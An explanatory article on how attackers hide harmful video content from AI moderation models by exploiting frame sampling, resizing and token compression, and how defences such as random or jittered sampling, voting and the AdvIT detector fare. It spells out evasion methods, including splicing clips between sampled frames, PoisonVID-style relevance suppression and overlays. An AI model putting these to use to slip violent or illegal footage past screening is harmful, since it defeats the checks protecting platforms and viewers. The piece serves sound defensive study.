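# Defending frame selection and image preprocessing in multimodal models

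## How a model chooses and prepares the frames it sees

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts images, sound or video as well as text. Before an uploaded video reaches the model, ordinary software selects some of its frames, resizes them and discards detail, because processing everything would take too much computation. Whatever the software discards cannot affect the model's answer, so an attacker who controls the file can try to hide content there. The usual concern is moderation, because platforms increasingly use these models to screen uploaded video, and an uploader may want a few seconds of violent footage to pass the screen while staying plainly visible to human viewers. Researchers have proposed defences that sample frames at random times, score frames with several models, clean the pixels, or resize images more carefully. How effective each defence can be depends heavily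 on which step it protects.

### From file to answer

The models most exposed are VideoLLMs, language models that answer questions about a video from a limited number of its frames. Suppose one receives a two-minute video at 30 frames per second and the question "Does this video contain violence?" Software first decodes the compressed file into 3,600 still images. *Why Is Video Still So Expensive?* (Steunou, Tevissen and El Yacoubi, 2026), a survey of 125 papers, divides the remaining work into four stages: choosing the frames and their resolution, encoding them with a vision model, reducing the result and converting it into a form the language model accepts, and running the language model on it together with the question.

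The vision encoder cuts each frame into square patches and turns every patch into a token, a list of numbers that the language model processes much like a piece of a word. T frames of H by W pixels, with patches P pixels wide, produce this many tokens:

T × (H / P) × (W / P)

A frame of 224 × 224 pixels, split into 16-pixel patches, becomes 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. All 3,600 frames would produce 705,600 tokens, compared with 6,272 for 32 frames. Computation can grow faster than the token count because part of a language model's work is comparing tokens with each other, and that part grows with the square of the number of tokens.

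So the system must discard most of the frames. Many systems first take a candidate pool, the frames a sampler will consider, and then keep a fixed number of them, the frame budget. *LDDR* (2026) builds its pool at one frame per second, which gives 120 candidates for the two-minute video. *Swift Sampling* (2026) starts from 128 evenly spaced frames and keeps 32. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses pools of roughly 60 to 130 candidates for videos of around a minute or two, and also keeps 32.

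The software then resizes the 32 remaining frames to the size the encoder expects. Resizing a high-definition frame from 1920 × 1080 pixels to 224 × 224 leaves about 2% of the original pixel count. The encoder produces 196 tokens per frame, and token compression merges or drops some of them. A common method averages neighbouring tokens, reducing each frame's 14 × 14 grid to 7 × 7, a quarter of the tokens. This leaves 1,568 tokens for the whole video. A small network called a projector converts them to the language model's format, the software adds the question, and the language model writes its answer.

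Some systems take more frames. In their paper on the PoisonVID attack, Cao and colleagues note that the open model Qwen3-VL natively takes up to 2,048 evenly spaced frames, which leaves almost nothing to select in a short clip. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* page gives 70 tokens per frame as the default for one model, so the two-minute video would need 8,400 tokens at one frame per second. TechDevNotes (2026), a third-party log of changes to Google's developer documentation, recorded in September 2026 that Gemini's default was one frame per second, and that it also had a newer mode in which the model moves along the timeline and loads only the frames it needs. The 32-frame pipeline is best read as the standard set-up in research on smaller open models. Systems with higher frame limits still have to select frames from longer videos, since an hour of footage at 30 frames per second has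 108,000 frames.

### Three ways of picking frames

Uniform sampling takes frames at equal time intervals, whatever they show, and usually includes the first and the last. A budget of 32 frames gives one frame about every 3.9 seconds of the two-minute video. The method needs no extra model, and most released VideoLLMs still use it by default.

Similarity-based sampling starts from a denser set of frames, computes a numerical summary of each, and removes frames that look too similar to others in the set. If a two-minute interview contains four seconds of fighting, the sample will probably include a frame of the fight, because it looks different from the rest of the video. But it may well include only one, because the frames of the fight look like each other.

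Neither method uses the question. Prompt-guided sampling does: it scores every candidate for relevance to the question and keeps the highest scorers. Write M for the candidate pool, N for the frame budget, q for a query derived from the user's prompt, and r(f, q) for the relevance score of frame f. The selected set is then

S = arg top-N { r(f, q) : f ∈ M }

or in words, the N frames in the pool with the largest scores. The scorer is usually a small vision-language model. CLIP, one popular choice, turns the frame and the text into two vectors and measures the angle between them. BLIP, another, can output a number between 0 and 1 for how well image and text match. In the interview example, the fight contributes four candidates at one frame per second, and under a question about violence all four should land near the top of the ranking.

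Real samplers often add to the basic rule. Differential Keyframe Selection (DKS) scores frames with CLIP and penalises those that resemble their neighbours. Adaptive Keyframe Sampling (AKS) uses a scorer such as BLIP and reserves some of its frames to cover the whole timeline. Frame Selection Augmented Generation (FRAG) scores 256 evenly spaced frames with a full VideoLLM, which takes more compute, and keeps the top 32 on relevance alone.

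Whether this scoring finds better frames depends on the question. *HAS* (2026), which introduces a sampler that adapts to the type of query, argues that existing methods mostly follow a single principle, such as even coverage or relevance, and cope badly when different questions need different evidence. Very brief events are a hard case. *Moment-Video* (2026) compared uniform sampling with versions of AKS and another selector, A.I.R., on 1,000 questions about such events, using 64 frames each time. Neither selector consistently improved accuracy. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy fell from 21.4% with uniform sampling to 21.2% and 20.5% with the two selectors; for Gemma-4-31B, it rose from 24.0% to 24.9% and 25.0%. AKS took more frames of some events but covered only 567 of the 609 events, compared with 582 for uniform sampling.

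### How attackers exploit the steps

The simplest attack requires no knowledge of the model. An attacker splices a short clip into an ordinary video and relies on it falling between sampled frames. Sampling 16 evenly spaced frames from the two-minute video leaves gaps of eight seconds, so a four-second clip can fit inside one.

Prompt-guided sampling makes a harmful clip harder to hide, because the sampler is likely to select the clip whenever the question concerns its content. PoisonVID counters this by faintly changing the clip's pixels. A person can still recognise the event, but the clip's relevance score falls towards zero, so the top-N rule does not select it. In tests on open models, the attack succeeded on 84% to 97% of videos, depending on the pairing of sampler and model.

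Other attacks don't depend on which frames are selected. An attacker can play the harmful clip in a small window in the corner of every frame, or blend it transparently over the whole picture. Every selected frame then contains the harmful content, and the attack works only if later stages lose it. An attacker can also exploit resizing by preparing an image in which some content appears only after the software shrinks it.

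### Harmful content that VideoLLMs fail to report

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, tested the splicing and overlay attacks in a study for AAAI, a large AI conference. They drew 200 ordinary videos at random from a public dataset and collected ten harmful clips in each of three categories: violence, crime and pornography. They paired every ordinary video with a random clip from each category and inserted it in three ways: replacing four seconds at a random point, playing in the bottom-right corner at a fifth of the frame's height and width, or covering the whole frame at 50% opacity. The imagined attacker cannot query the model and has no access to its internals. Five open VideoLLMs then answered a yes-or-no question about the category in question, and the researchers counted how often the answer was no. They call this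 share the harmfulness omission rate. Averaged over the five models, in percent:

| Insertion method | Violence | Crime | Pornography | Lowest single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-second replacement | 99 | 91 | 100 | 78 |
| Corner window | 98 | 87 | 76 | 41 |
| Transparent overlay | 93 | 82 | 93 | 61 |

The last column gives the lowest rate for any one model in any one category.

Frames that the sampler skipped don't fully explain the first row. In a two-minute video with 16 evenly spaced frames, a four-second clip at a random position falls between the sampled frames only about half the time. With 32 frames, at least one always lands on the clip. The models still missed between 93% and 100% of these videos on average, so a harmful frame probably often reached the model and made no difference. A simulation in the longer version that Cao, Song and colleagues posted in 2025 under the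 same title supports this. With 16 sampled frames, a clip shorter than 6% of the video never appeared in more than one of them. In an hour-long video with 32 frames, even a clip of three and a half minutes would appear in two at most.

A further test located some of the loss after the vision encoder. The researchers compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its own encoder, SigLIP, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless videos per category. Both did well on the harmless videos, but the full model did markedly worse than the encoder alone on the harmful ones. The researchers attribute this to the language model relying on text and underusing what the encoder supplies.

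These numbers may overstate the attacks' effect, because a model that answers "no" to everything would score 100% on this measure without any attack. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B missed every clip under both replacement and transparent overlay, but it flagged 59% of the pornographic clips in the corner window, so it does not always answer "no". The evidence is better for LLaVA-Video-7B, which can recognise the material when it is large enough, because its omission rate fell below 20% in all three categories once the corner window reached half the frame's height and width. Measuring omission rates across window sizes for the other four models would show how much of their failure comes from the attack and how much from general weakness at the task.

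However, a "yes" did not always show that the model had identified the harmful event. When Cao and colleagues asked when the event occurred in a video lasting 1 minute 52 seconds, one answer was around 59 minutes.

They also tried three remedies: denser sampling, relevance-based sampling, and a separate image model to check frames. The omission rate stayed between 71% and 95%. ShareGPT4Video, which picks key frames instead of evenly spaced ones, failed too. They concluded that the small number of frames matters more than the rule for choosing them. That seems too strong, because the rule clearly can matter. In the PoisonVID experiments, plain four-second replacement worked on only about 17% of videos when FRAG chose the frames. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because the scorer's query was a caption of the harmful clip, which a real moderator couldn't supply.

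### Omission, suppression and what a defence can reach

*Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two failures that are mixed together in those results. In omission, the model selects none of the harmful frames, or too few to matter. In suppression, the model selects harmful frames, but their content is lost during encoding and token compression, which produce nearly the same output as they would for a harmless video.

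Both failures can occur without an attacker. *Moment-Video* gave three models every frame of the source video for 43 questions, so omitted frames cannot explain their errors. The models answered 9, 5 and 13 of the questions correctly.

To undo omission, a defence has to act before frame selection or change the selection itself. Many defences instead clean the selected images before the model reads them. If d is the cleaning step and f the model, the answer changes from f(S, q) to f(d(S), q), which still excludes the harmful frames outside S. A defence that receives 32 frames can sharpen, denoise or rebuild them, but it has no access to a fight that happened in the video between two of those frames. At best, it helps with the occasional harmful frame that was selected.

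Cleaning the frames may not fix suppression, even though the evidence is present in them, because token compression and the language model come after the cleaning step and can lose the content again. Zhu and colleagues found that turning off compression, a change to the model rather than its input, raised detection in some of the models they tested.

### Two senses of poisoning, and how to score a defence

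"Poisoning" has two meanings in this field. In PoisonVID it means altering a frame so that the scorer, which is unchanged from its release, gives it a wrong score. In the older and more common sense, it means tampering with the data or weights from which a component was made, such as by planting a backdoor, behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger switches it on. Most research on attacking frame selection concerns altered inputs. There is no particular reason to expect a defence against one kind of poisoning to work against the other. A tool that searches training data for corrupted examples, for instance, will find nothing wrong if only the input frames were altered.

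Two measures recur in tests of defences. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. For moderation, this is the share of doctored videos in which the model fails to recognise the harmful event, so the omission rate in the AAAI study is an attack success rate under another name. Harmful detection rate, which Zhu and colleagues use, starts from the failures:

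harmful detection rate = (missed videos that the model flags once the defence is on) / (harmful videos that it missed without the defence)

Attack success rate and harmful detection rate are easy to confuse because they have different denominators. If an attack gets 180 of 200 videos past a moderation model, its success rate is 90%. A defence with a harmful detection rate of 10% catches 18 of those 180. If the model still catches the other 20, 162 of the 200 videos get through, and the attack success rate drops to 81%.

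A defence should be judged on clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs nobody has tampered with, as well as on detection rate. A defence that made the model answer "yes" to every video would have a 100% detection rate, but it would also flag harmless holiday videos, so it would be little use for moderation. Cleaning an image can also reduce clean accuracy, because it can remove real detail along with the attacker's changes.

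The hardest test of a defence is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. Many attacks on VideoLLMs assume an undefended system, so a defence can look good against them just because they weren't designed to defeat it. In the PoisonVID paper, Cao and colleagues treat the protection they measured for the two most promising defences as an upper limit, because an attacker who knew which extra models a defence uses could target those models too.

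## Sampling frames at random times: the Google Video Intelligence case

In April 2017, Google had recently released its Cloud Video Intelligence API, which takes a video and returns labels for its objects and scenes, along with the times of scene changes. The API picked frames by a fixed rule, as most VideoLLMs still do, although it was not a VideoLLM itself. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, worked out that rule without access to the system's internals and used it to control the labels the API returned. They proposed sampling frames at random times as a remedy. This is probably the simplest defence of frame selection, and we can calculate how much it helps with a little arithmetic.

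### How one image per second determined the labels

The researchers first sent the API the same video several times. The results were identical down to the confidence scores, so the service was not sampling at random. They then made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same picture of a building, and the API returned labels such as "building" and "facade". When they replaced the first frame of every second with a picture of a car, every label was about cars, although 24 of every 25 frames still showed the building. When they replaced any other frame of each second instead, the API returned only building labels. The pattern held for videos of different lengths, frame rates and formats. Evidently the API labelled a video using only the first frame of each second.

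An uploader who knows which moments the API samples can choose the labels. Hosseini and colleagues inserted pictures of a car, a building, a plate of food and a laptop into three of Google's sample videos. In all 12 combinations, the API's top label matched the inserted picture, with 95% to 99% confidence. Inserting one image every two seconds was enough. Viewers would still follow the original video, because a frame at 25 frames per second lasts 40 milliseconds and people need about 50 to take in a picture. The researchers warn that an uploader could get illegal footage past a filter by inserting innocent pictures at the sampled moments.

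In the splicing attack on VideoLLMs, the attacker hides a few harmful seconds between the sampled frames. In the Google case, the attacker supplied the frames that were sampled, which hid the rest of the video. Random sampling is much better at preventing this kind of label hijacking than at finding a short hidden clip.

### The countermeasure and its test

Hosseini and colleagues suggested keeping the rate of one frame per second but choosing the frame at random. If the attacker replaces K of the r frames in each second, each sampled frame has a K/r chance of being one the attacker inserted. At 25 frames per second, with one frame replaced in each second, the chance is 4%.

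With random sampling, there would still be about a 91% chance (1 − 0.96^60) that at least one of the 60 frames the software reads from a one-minute video is an inserted image. But on average only 2.4 of the 60 would be inserted images, down from all 60 previously. The paper's appendix shows that sampling more frames per second leaves this share about the same.

The researchers could not change Google's software to sample frames at random, so they inserted images at random times instead. With sampling on a fixed schedule, this should give the same mixture of frames as random sampling from a video with images inserted on a fixed schedule. They replaced two randomly chosen frames in every second, so the inserted image should make up 8% of the sampled frames on average. The API returned mostly the same labels as for the original video, and none related to the inserted image.

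This defence should also hold against an attacker who knows about it. To dominate a random sample, the attacker would have to replace a large part of the video, which viewers would notice. But the test was limited. The paper does not report the number of videos, and because the API still sampled at regular intervals, the test couldn't show whether irregular intervals hurt ordinary labelling.

### Making randomness reproducible

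*Non-deterministic video frame sampling to thwart frame insertion attacks* (Lee, 2017) addresses that last question. Lee published the same idea on 20 September 2017 as a defensive publication, which puts an invention on public record so that others can't patent it. The scheme starts at a random moment within the first interval and then varies the sampling times by up to 25% of an interval in either direction. Lee compared the precision (the share of returned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the system returns) of fixed and randomised sampling, and found no difference. This is weak evidence because Lee does not name the dataset, but nothing in the disclosure suggests a large loss of precision or recall.

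A moderation system whose verdict changes from run to run is hard to audit, so Lee's scheme generates its random times from a seed, a starting number unique to each video. The same video then always yields the same frames. The platform can derive the seed from the file's contents, an identifier it assigns, the user's identifier, or a combination of these. Uploaders must not be able to predict or influence the seed.

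If the seed depends on the file's contents, a trivially edited copy gets new sampling times. An uploader with unlimited attempts will eventually get times that let the attack succeed, so a platform that relies on random sampling should probably also limit repeated uploads or link them to each other.

It isn't clear whether Google adopted any of this. *Adversarially Robust Frame Sampling with Bounded Irregularities* (Li and Wang, 2020) describes the "original service" in the past tense. Since Li worked at Google AI, the wording suggests that the service had changed by then, but the paper doesn't name a replacement.

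### How irregular the sampling has to be

The least disruptive option is to shift the whole grid of sampling times by one random amount. Li and Wang reject it because an attacker needs only a few attempts to find a favourable shift. If the attacker inserts one image per second into a video at 25 frames per second, every sampled frame would show the inserted image in about one upload in 25. Inserted frames would still make up 4% of the samples on average, but they would be concentrated in those uploads, and the attacker may need only one.

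Their alternative, jittering with reflection, divides the video into equal segments of length t and takes one frame from each. The algorithm picks a random moment in the first segment, then finds each later moment by adding t and a small random jitter to the previous one. If the result falls outside its own segment, the algorithm reflects it back across the boundary. Every moment in a segment is equally likely to be sampled, so there are no blind spots, and the gap between neighbouring samples never differs from t by more than the maximum jitter. The dependence between samples fades exponentially with their distance in the video, so knowing the position of one is little help in predicting distant ones.

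Li and Wang prove that if certain frames keep recurring through a video, the chance that the sampler misses them all falls exponentially with the total time they occupy. This result applies well to the Google case, where the recurring frames are the original video, but it is of little use for a clip that appears once for four seconds.

They also tested the jitter on YouTube-8M, a dataset of about six million labelled videos, where a classifier's score fell slightly as the jitter grew. They point out that a video's topic rarely depends on exactly which frames the software reads. The choice of frames may matter more for questions about brief events.

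### A four-second clip in a 136-second video

Suppose a VideoLLM samples 32 evenly spaced frames from a 136-second video, one every 4.25 seconds. An attacker who knows the sampling times can replace four seconds between two samples with violent footage, and the model will receive none of that footage each time it processes the video.

Now let the sampler take one candidate frame per second and draw 32 of the 136 at random. The clip occupies four candidates, and the chance of missing all four is

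(104 × 103 × 102 × 101) / (136 × 135 × 134 × 133) ≈ 0.34

So the sampler misses the clip 34% of the time. That is much better than missing it every time, but purely random draws bunch together in some places and leave long gaps in others.

Drawing one random moment from each 4.25-second segment avoids the longest gaps. If the 4-second clip lies entirely within one segment, the sampler catches it with probability 4/4.25, or 94%. If half the clip lies in each of two adjacent segments, each segment's sample has a 47% chance of landing on it, and both miss 28% of the time. The sampler catches the clip between 72% and 94% of the time, depending on where it lies. A defender should plan for 72%, because an attacker who knows the segment boundaries will choose the worst position.

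Jittering with reflection does better in this example. Neighbouring samples stay close to 4.25 seconds apart, so the clip rarely falls between them. With a maximum jitter of 10% of the interval, the sampler misses the clip about 6% of the time, wherever it lies. More randomness isn't always safer, because heavier jitter makes the sample times harder to predict but also creates more gaps longer than four seconds.

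| Sampling rule | Frames read | Chance of missing the clip at its worst position |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid known to the attacker | 32 | 100% |
| Random draw from 136 candidates | 32 | 34% |
| One independent random moment per segment | 32 | 28% |
| Jittering with reflection, 10% jitter | 32 | about 6% |
| Four independent random draws | 128 | about 1% |
| Fixed grid, four times as dense | 128 | 0% |

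Four independent draws of 32 frames reduce the miss rate to 0.34^4, about 1%, but use four times as many frames. The last row shows that a defender who can process 128 frames doesn't need randomness here. An even grid of 128 frames has gaps of just over a second, so at least three samples always land on the clip.

Repeated random draws make more sense when the model can't take 128 frames at once, or when long inputs require too much computation. For the part of the model's work that grows with the square of the token count, four passes over 32 frames need only a quarter of the computation of one pass over 128. *Test-Time Temporal Sampling for Efficient MLLM Video Understanding* (2025) uses this reduction to run a model on several short random samples of a video. The method is meant to improve speed and accuracy, but the same approach is useful for security because computation grows in proportion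 to the number of samples, while the chance of missing an important moment shrinks exponentially.

Sampling at random times can't make up for sampling far too few frames. If 32 frames are chosen at random from an hour-long video with one candidate frame per second, the chance that any of them shows part of a given four-second clip is only about 3.5%.

### Voting over random subsets

A system that draws several samples has to combine the answers somehow. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this with VideoLLMs, in each case to improve accuracy:

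- *MLLM Frame Subset Ensembling for Audio-Visual Video QA* (2026) draws ten random subsets of frames, gets one answer from each, and takes a majority vote on open-ended questions.
- *Video Parallel Scaling* (2025) gives parallel runs of a model different frames and combines their predictions, in one experiment by majority vote.
- *From Trial to Triumph* (2025) draws one random frame from each of 32 segments, repeats this to get several answers, and keeps the one with the highest score under its own reward function.

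Majority voting is also attractive for security because its robustness can be proved. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) wanted an image classifier whose answer an attacker could not change by altering a few pixels. Their method drops most of the pixels at random and classifies what is left. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the most frequent answer. An altered pixel can affect a vote only if it was kept for that vote.

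Let d be the number of pixels in the image, k the number kept for each vote, and ρ the number the attacker alters. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The share of votes that include at least one altered pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

The attacker can therefore move any answer's share of the votes by at most Δ. If the leading answer has a share above 0.5 + Δ, it keeps its majority whatever the attacker does to those ρ pixels. Such a proof is called a certificate.

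Levine and Feizi worked only with pixels, so applying their theorem to video frames is an inference, but the counting doesn't depend on what the items are. Take the 136 candidate frames, let the attacker alter any four, and let each vote use four frames:

Δ = 1 − (132 × 131 × 130 × 129) / (136 × 135 × 134 × 133) ≈ 0.11

About 11% of the subsets contain an altered frame. A label with more than about 61% of the votes cannot be overturned.

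This works only if the subsets are small. If each vote used the usual 32 frames, 66% of the votes would include an altered frame, and even a unanimous result could not be certified. In this example, the largest subset that can give any certificate is 21 frames.

The proof also requires the other 132 frames to stay unchanged. Inserting footage instead of replacing it breaks this assumption by shifting every later frame, and re-compressing the file may break it by changing all of them slightly. The closest published work on video seems to be *Smooth-Reduce* (2022), which certifies video classifiers by adding noise and combining predictions over parts of a video. Such certificates cover small changes to pixel values, so they don't help when someone replaces whole frames.

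Certification also takes a lot of computation. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 votes to find the leading answer and another 10,000 to estimate its share with 95% confidence. With the same procedure, a VideoLLM would have to answer the question about 11,000 times per video. A defender could use fewer votes. With 100, about 70 would have to agree to establish with 95% confidence that the leading answer's true share exceeds 61%.

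Accuracy on clean images fell too. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, it fell from about 76% to 61% when the defense protected the median image against changes to 16 pixels. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, it fell from 93% to 78% when the defense protected the median image against changes to seven. These classifiers were trained on images with missing pixels. Without similar training, an ordinary VideoLLM given four frames from a two-minute video might lose more accuracy, especially on questions about the order of events.

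### Why a moderator should not take the majority

Majority voting suits the Google case because the inserted images misrepresent the video and the software should ignore them. In content moderation, it could discard the few odd frames that the software needs to detect.

In the 136-second video with four seconds of violence, about 89% of the four-frame subsets contain no violent frame. Even a model that recognised violence every time it received a violent frame would answer "yes" in only 11% of the votes, and the video would pass. The certificate also protects this wrong verdict, because it proves that four violent frames cannot overturn "harmless".

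A moderator needs a rule closer to any-hit, which flags the video if any subset gives a "yes". As a check that would fit this rule, Cao and colleagues suggest having an image model examine randomly selected frames before the VideoLLM reads the video. They expect image models to spot fine detail better because these models usually skip token compression. *MLLM Frame Subset Ensembling for Audio-Visual Video QA* also describes the earlier system VidCtx, which answers from one frame at a time and combines the results by taking the maximum, so a single strong frame can decide the outcome.

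Any-hit rules increase false alarms. If a model wrongly flags 1% of harmless samples, an any-hit rule applied to ten independent samples will flag a harmless video with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. A platform that receives a million harmless videos a day would get 96,000 false flags, compared with 10,000 if it checked one sample per video.

Ten four-frame subsets would also include the violent clip only about 70% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes 25 subsets, but then 22% of harmless videos trigger a false alarm. Requiring two hits out of ten subsets cuts false alarms to 0.4%, but the system then catches the clip only 32% of the time, even if the model never overlooks a violent frame. These false-alarm rates assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely. If the model misclassifies one subset from a boxing match, it will probably misclassify others, so false alarms should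 grow more slowly as subsets are added. Even so, flagging a video after a single hit is better suited to choosing videos for closer review than to removing them automatically.

### The missing tests on VideoLLMs

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested random or jittered sampling as a defence against attacks on a VideoLLM. Zhu and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had designed a defence explicitly for attacks that exploit frame sampling and compression, and called for guarantees about which parts of a video the sampler covers. *Before It Fades* (2026) jittered the sampling times of one VideoLLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only on untampered videos, where accuracy barely changed.

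Some indirect evidence suggests that shifting the sampling times at random would have changed little. In Cao and colleagues' AAAI study, the four-second clips were at random positions, and the models missed nearly all of them. A randomly placed clip under a fixed sampling grid is nearly equivalent to a fixed clip under a randomly shifted grid, by the same role swap that Hosseini and colleagues used.

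Random sampling keeps the attacker from choosing where the clip falls relative to the sampled frames, but it doesn't give the model more harmful frames. In the 136-second example, a random draw of 32 frames contains 0.94 frames of the clip on average, the same as an evenly spaced grid would if the clip were placed at random. The draw contains two or more clip frames only 24% of the time. It contains exactly one 43% of the time, and one violent frame among 31 harmless ones rarely changes the answer.

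Small subsets might help here, since a violent frame in a subset of four makes up a quarter of the input. Whether a VideoLLM would then report the frame is unknown but easy to test.

Random sampling has one clear advantage against PoisonVID, because it uses no relevance score that the attacker could lower. In the PoisonVID paper, Cao and colleagues found that samplers that ignore the score kept the same frames under attack.

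### Attacks that alter every frame

These calculations assume that the attacker changed only some of the frames. Attackers who don't know how a model samples can change all of them instead. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) describes an attack on video models that alters videos frame by frame, and notes that changing only selected frames may fail when models sample differently.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, measured how much this matters. Their attack, I2V-MLLM, adds faint pixel changes that make a VideoLLM answer questions wrongly, and they designed it without access to the models they attacked. It computes changes for 30% of the frames, spaced through the video, and then copies each change to the neighbouring frames until the whole video is covered. The researchers tested it with and without the copying step on four VideoLLMs, counting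 only questions that the model had answered correctly on the clean video:

| Model | Success without copying | Success with copying |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 38% | 48% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 23% | 46% |
| VideoChat | 24% | 63% |
| Video-LLaMA | 46% | 75% |
| Average | 33% | 58% |

The 25-point difference is roughly how much uncertainty about sampling weakened the attack, and the copying step made up for it. None of the four models sampled at random as a defence, but the attack would work much the same way if they did, because every frame they could draw already carries the alteration. Changing the sampling times therefore doesn't prevent this attack, or one that plays a harmful clip in the corner of every frame.

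## Detecting altered frames by comparing them with their neighbours

A defender can also look for altered pixels, which is easier in video than in still images. At 25 frames per second, consecutive frames are usually almost identical, so a model should give almost the same output for both. If the output changes sharply while the picture barely changes, someone may have tampered with the frame.

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced a detector that compares each frame with its neighbours to find altered ones. It predates VideoLLMs by several years, but researchers still use it as a baseline for newer defences.

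### How AdvIT works

To check a frame, AdvIT takes an earlier frame and estimates the optical flow between the two, a map of how far each part of the picture has moved. It adds a little random noise to this map and shifts the earlier frame's pixels along it to produce a pseudo-frame, a prediction of what the frame under test should look like. AdvIT runs the protected model on the real frame and the pseudo-frame and measures how much the outputs differ. It can repeat this with several earlier frames. If the difference is too large, it flags the frame.

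The method works because attackers usually tailor their pixel changes closely to one frame. The pseudo-frame takes its pixels from a different frame, so it doesn't contain those changes, and the model's output for it should be close to correct.

AdvIT measures disagreement differently for different tasks. For object detection, it takes each box that the model draws in the pseudo-frame, finds the box in the real frame that overlaps it most, and averages these overlaps. A low average suggests that the frame was altered. The measure ignores the labels on the boxes, so it would presumably miss an attack that changed only the labels.

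For action recognition, the model outputs a probability for each label. Write P for the probabilities from the real frames and Q for those from the pseudo-frames. The inconsistency score adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, in both directions:

c = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) = Σ (Pᵢ − Qᵢ) × ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

AdvIT computes this score over all the frames of a clip, but an example with one frame and two labels shows the scale. Suppose the model gives the pseudo-frame an 85% chance of showing surfing and a 15% chance of showing sailing. If it gives the untampered real frame 90% and 10%, the score is 0.02. If an attacker has altered the real frame so that the model gives it 10% and 90%, the score is 2.9.

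### What the original tests found

Xiao and colleagues tested four tasks: labelling every pixel in a frame, locating people's joints, detecting objects and recognising actions. They report detecting more than 95% of attacked frames, with each detection taking 0.03 to 0.4 seconds.

The supplement gives more detailed results for the first three tasks as AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked frame as more suspicious than a random clean one. With two established attacks, Houdini and DAG, Xiao and colleagues measured an AUC between 97% and 100% in every setting. Stronger pixel changes made detection harder in two of these tasks. As the maximum change rose from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, the AUC fell from 98% to 96% for locating joints and from 98% to 84% for detecting objects. Comparing with five earlier frames instead of one raised the object-detection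 AUC to 95%. The pseudo-frames don't have to be accurate. In the pixel-labelling task, AdvIT still detected every attack after the researchers added enough noise to more than triple the prediction error.

They also ran an adaptive attack, searching for changes that would fool the model on both the real frame and its pseudo-frames, averaged over 30 draws of the random noise at each step. The detection rate stayed almost the same. This is encouraging, but the attack adjusted only the current frame. Because the pseudo-frame's pixels come from an earlier frame, the attacker could influence the pseudo-frame only by distorting the motion estimate. Someone uploading a video controls every frame and can alter the earlier ones to match.

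### Alterations that repeat from frame to frame

AdvIT works only when the alteration differs between neighbouring frames. In the original tests, it worked even when the attacker had also altered the earlier frames, because the attack computed the changes for each frame independently.

In *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, Song, Cong and colleagues (2024) tested AdvIT on attacks with smoother changes, including noise patterns that apply across many videos and attacks that restyle the whole picture. They compared each frame with three earlier ones and flagged a video if its inconsistency score, averaged over five frames, exceeded 1. Across 3,911 attacked videos, AdvIT's detection rate ranged from 9% to 31%, depending on the attack, dataset and classifier. It also flagged 3.2% of clean videos from one dataset and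 4.1% from the other.

Song and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, so they had little incentive to tune AdvIT well. But they note that earlier studies of such attacks also found low rates, and better tuning probably wouldn't close a gap this large. At these rates AdvIT would be little use to a large platform. Suppose a platform receives a million clean videos and 1,000 attacked ones a day, and AdvIT catches 12% of the attacked ones, as it did for one of the noise attacks. It would flag 120 attacked videos and 32,000 clean ones, so a reviewer would check about 270 flagged videos for each real attack.

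PoisonVID is an extreme case of a repeating alteration, because it adds exactly the same pattern to every frame of the harmful clip. If f₁ and f₂ are neighbouring frames and δ is the pattern, then

(f₂ + δ) − (f₁ + δ) = f₂ − f₁

The attack leaves the difference between the frames unchanged. The pseudo-frame also inherits the pattern from the earlier frame, so if the pattern makes a scorer err on one, it will probably make it err on the other. Cao and colleagues say this is why AdvIT lowered PoisonVID's average success rate by only two percentage points.

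The explanation is exact only where the picture doesn't move. When something moves, AdvIT shifts the pattern along with it, while the pattern in the real frame stays fixed to the pixel grid. The pseudo-frame then contains a displaced copy, which may be less effective. A detector might use this difference in footage with a lot of movement, but AdvIT's poor result suggests that the effect is small or that AdvIT isn't sensitive to it.

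A later detector, *PAT* (2021), probably has the same weakness. It avoids optical flow and trains a network on "transition frames", which keep only what changes between a frame and its two neighbours. The training uses artificial alterations, so the defender doesn't need examples of real attacks. But a pattern that is identical in all three frames would largely cancel out before reaching the network.

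Recent research gives attackers another reason to repeat their alterations. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) studies faint changes that people can add to their own videos to stop others from using the videos in video generators. Changes that were more consistent over time kept more of their strength after processing such as averaging adjacent frames. The paper also notes that constraining the pattern tightly leaves less freedom to make it effective. PoisonVID's high success rates suggest that this limitation is minor for an attacker who only needs to lower a relevance score.

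### Frames too far apart to compare

AdvIT also needs neighbours close enough in time for software to estimate the motion between them. At 30 frames per second, someone walking at normal speed moves about five centimetres between adjacent frames. Between frames four seconds apart, they move more than five metres and may have left the picture or turned around. The camera may also have cut to another scene. Shifting the pixels of one frame is then not a sensible way to predict the next, so the model's outputs will often differ even on unaltered videos.

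If a VideoLLM takes 32 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, they are almost four seconds apart, so running AdvIT on them would be pointless. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about video defences in general, after finding that VideoPure, which uses motion between frames to clean a video, did no better than methods that clean each frame separately.

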